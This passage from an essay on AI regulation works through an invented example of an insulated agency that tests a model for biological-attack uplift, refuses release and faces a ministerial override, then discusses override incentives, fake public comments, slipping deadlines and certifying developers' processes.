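Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country whose constitution allows insulated agencies combines these devices. After hearing from a citizens' assembly, its legislature decides that no model may add more than one expected biological attack per century. The law gives the public the benefit of the doubt, so the agency must use the high end of the likely range. As in the earlier uplift example, 20 people a year would seriously try, and success at one laboratory step leads to an attack in 1 per cent of cases. The limit then allows a model to raise the success rate at that step by up to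 5 percentage points (20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 attacks a year).

A developer submits a model. The agency's testers and an auditor chosen by lot give 400 volunteers access to it and another 400 only an internet search. In the first group, 32 people succeed at a harmless version of the step, compared with 20 in the second. The best estimate is that the model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points, which is within the limit. But the high end of the range is about 6.4 points, or one extra attack every 78 years, so the board refuses.

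| Day | Who acts | What happens | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Submits the model | That a review has begun |
| 30 | Testers and auditor | Report the result | The estimate and its range, but not the laboratory task |
| 35 | Agency's board | Refuses release by 4 votes to 1 | Each member's vote and reasons |
| 40 | Developer | Asks the minister to overrule | The application |
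| 50 | Advisory panel and legislative committee | Assess the benefits and question both sides | The panel's opinion and the hearing |
| 54 | Minister | Allows vetted hospitals to use the model for 90 days | The order, the minister's reasons and the board's reply |
| 144 | Legislature | Extends the permission or lets it lapse | The vote |

Security-cleared members of the legislative committee would see the full results. The minister could argue that the benefits justified an exception, but could not dispute the test. If she missed her deadline, the refusal would stand. A US whistleblower bill uses a deadline in a similar way. According to Asterisk, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not ruled on the complaint within 180 days.

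The override would not apply to a model that people can download, because the permission's expiry after 90 days would not remove copies that had already spread. If the board approved a model that the minister considered dangerous, she could halt its release for 72 hours and then ask a court to extend the halt, as in ARI's plan. Politicians could therefore stop a release quickly but could allow one only slowly and for a limited group.

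In the United States, the President could dismiss the board. In the nearest lawful version, a protected congressional office would publish the test result and the Commerce Secretary would make the decision. The statute could require the Secretary to give reasons for approving a model above the limit, and could make that approval expire unless Congress extended it by law.

### Commitment, consultation and speed

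An override brings back some of the temptation that insulation was meant to remove. In the earlier illustration, a lab made a profit of 3 if it did the safety work and 5 if it skipped the work and still got approval. If the agency refuses unsafe models but the minister overrules it with probability p, skipping is worth 5p on average, so the lab does the work if p is below 60 per cent. If the safety work cost 4 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. German ministers have rescued fewer than one in twenty blocked mergers, which is below both thresholds. But a frontier developer would probably have more influence over a government than most merging companies do, and labs would notice if ministers always overruled the agency for the same developer.

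Organised interests can also flood a consultation with fake comments. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. Random selection makes an assembly harder to pack, though whoever chooses its expert witnesses still has influence. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) identifies more than 20 works that propose or analyse such an agency, but still lists the benefits and drawbacks of different forms of public input among the open questions.

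Official deadlines also tend to slip. In 2016 Germany's economy minister allowed the supermarket chain Edeka to take over a rival, Kaiser's Tengelmann, almost a year after the Cartel Office had blocked the deal. A court then suspended the permit over doubts about the minister's impartiality, and the takeover went ahead only at the end of the year.

Even the 54 days in the example would be too long for a developer that updated its model every six weeks, and recruiting 800 volunteers could easily take longer than the 30 days allowed. The agency could keep a pool of volunteers ready and begin testing before training finished. It could also exempt small updates from a new review, but somebody would have to decide which updates were small.

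Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's safety processes and monitoring them continuously, instead of certifying each version of a model. This would keep up with frequent updates much better. But it would also make the agency's work harder for the public to check, because outsiders can judge whether a test result exceeds a published limit more easily than whether a process is good enough.
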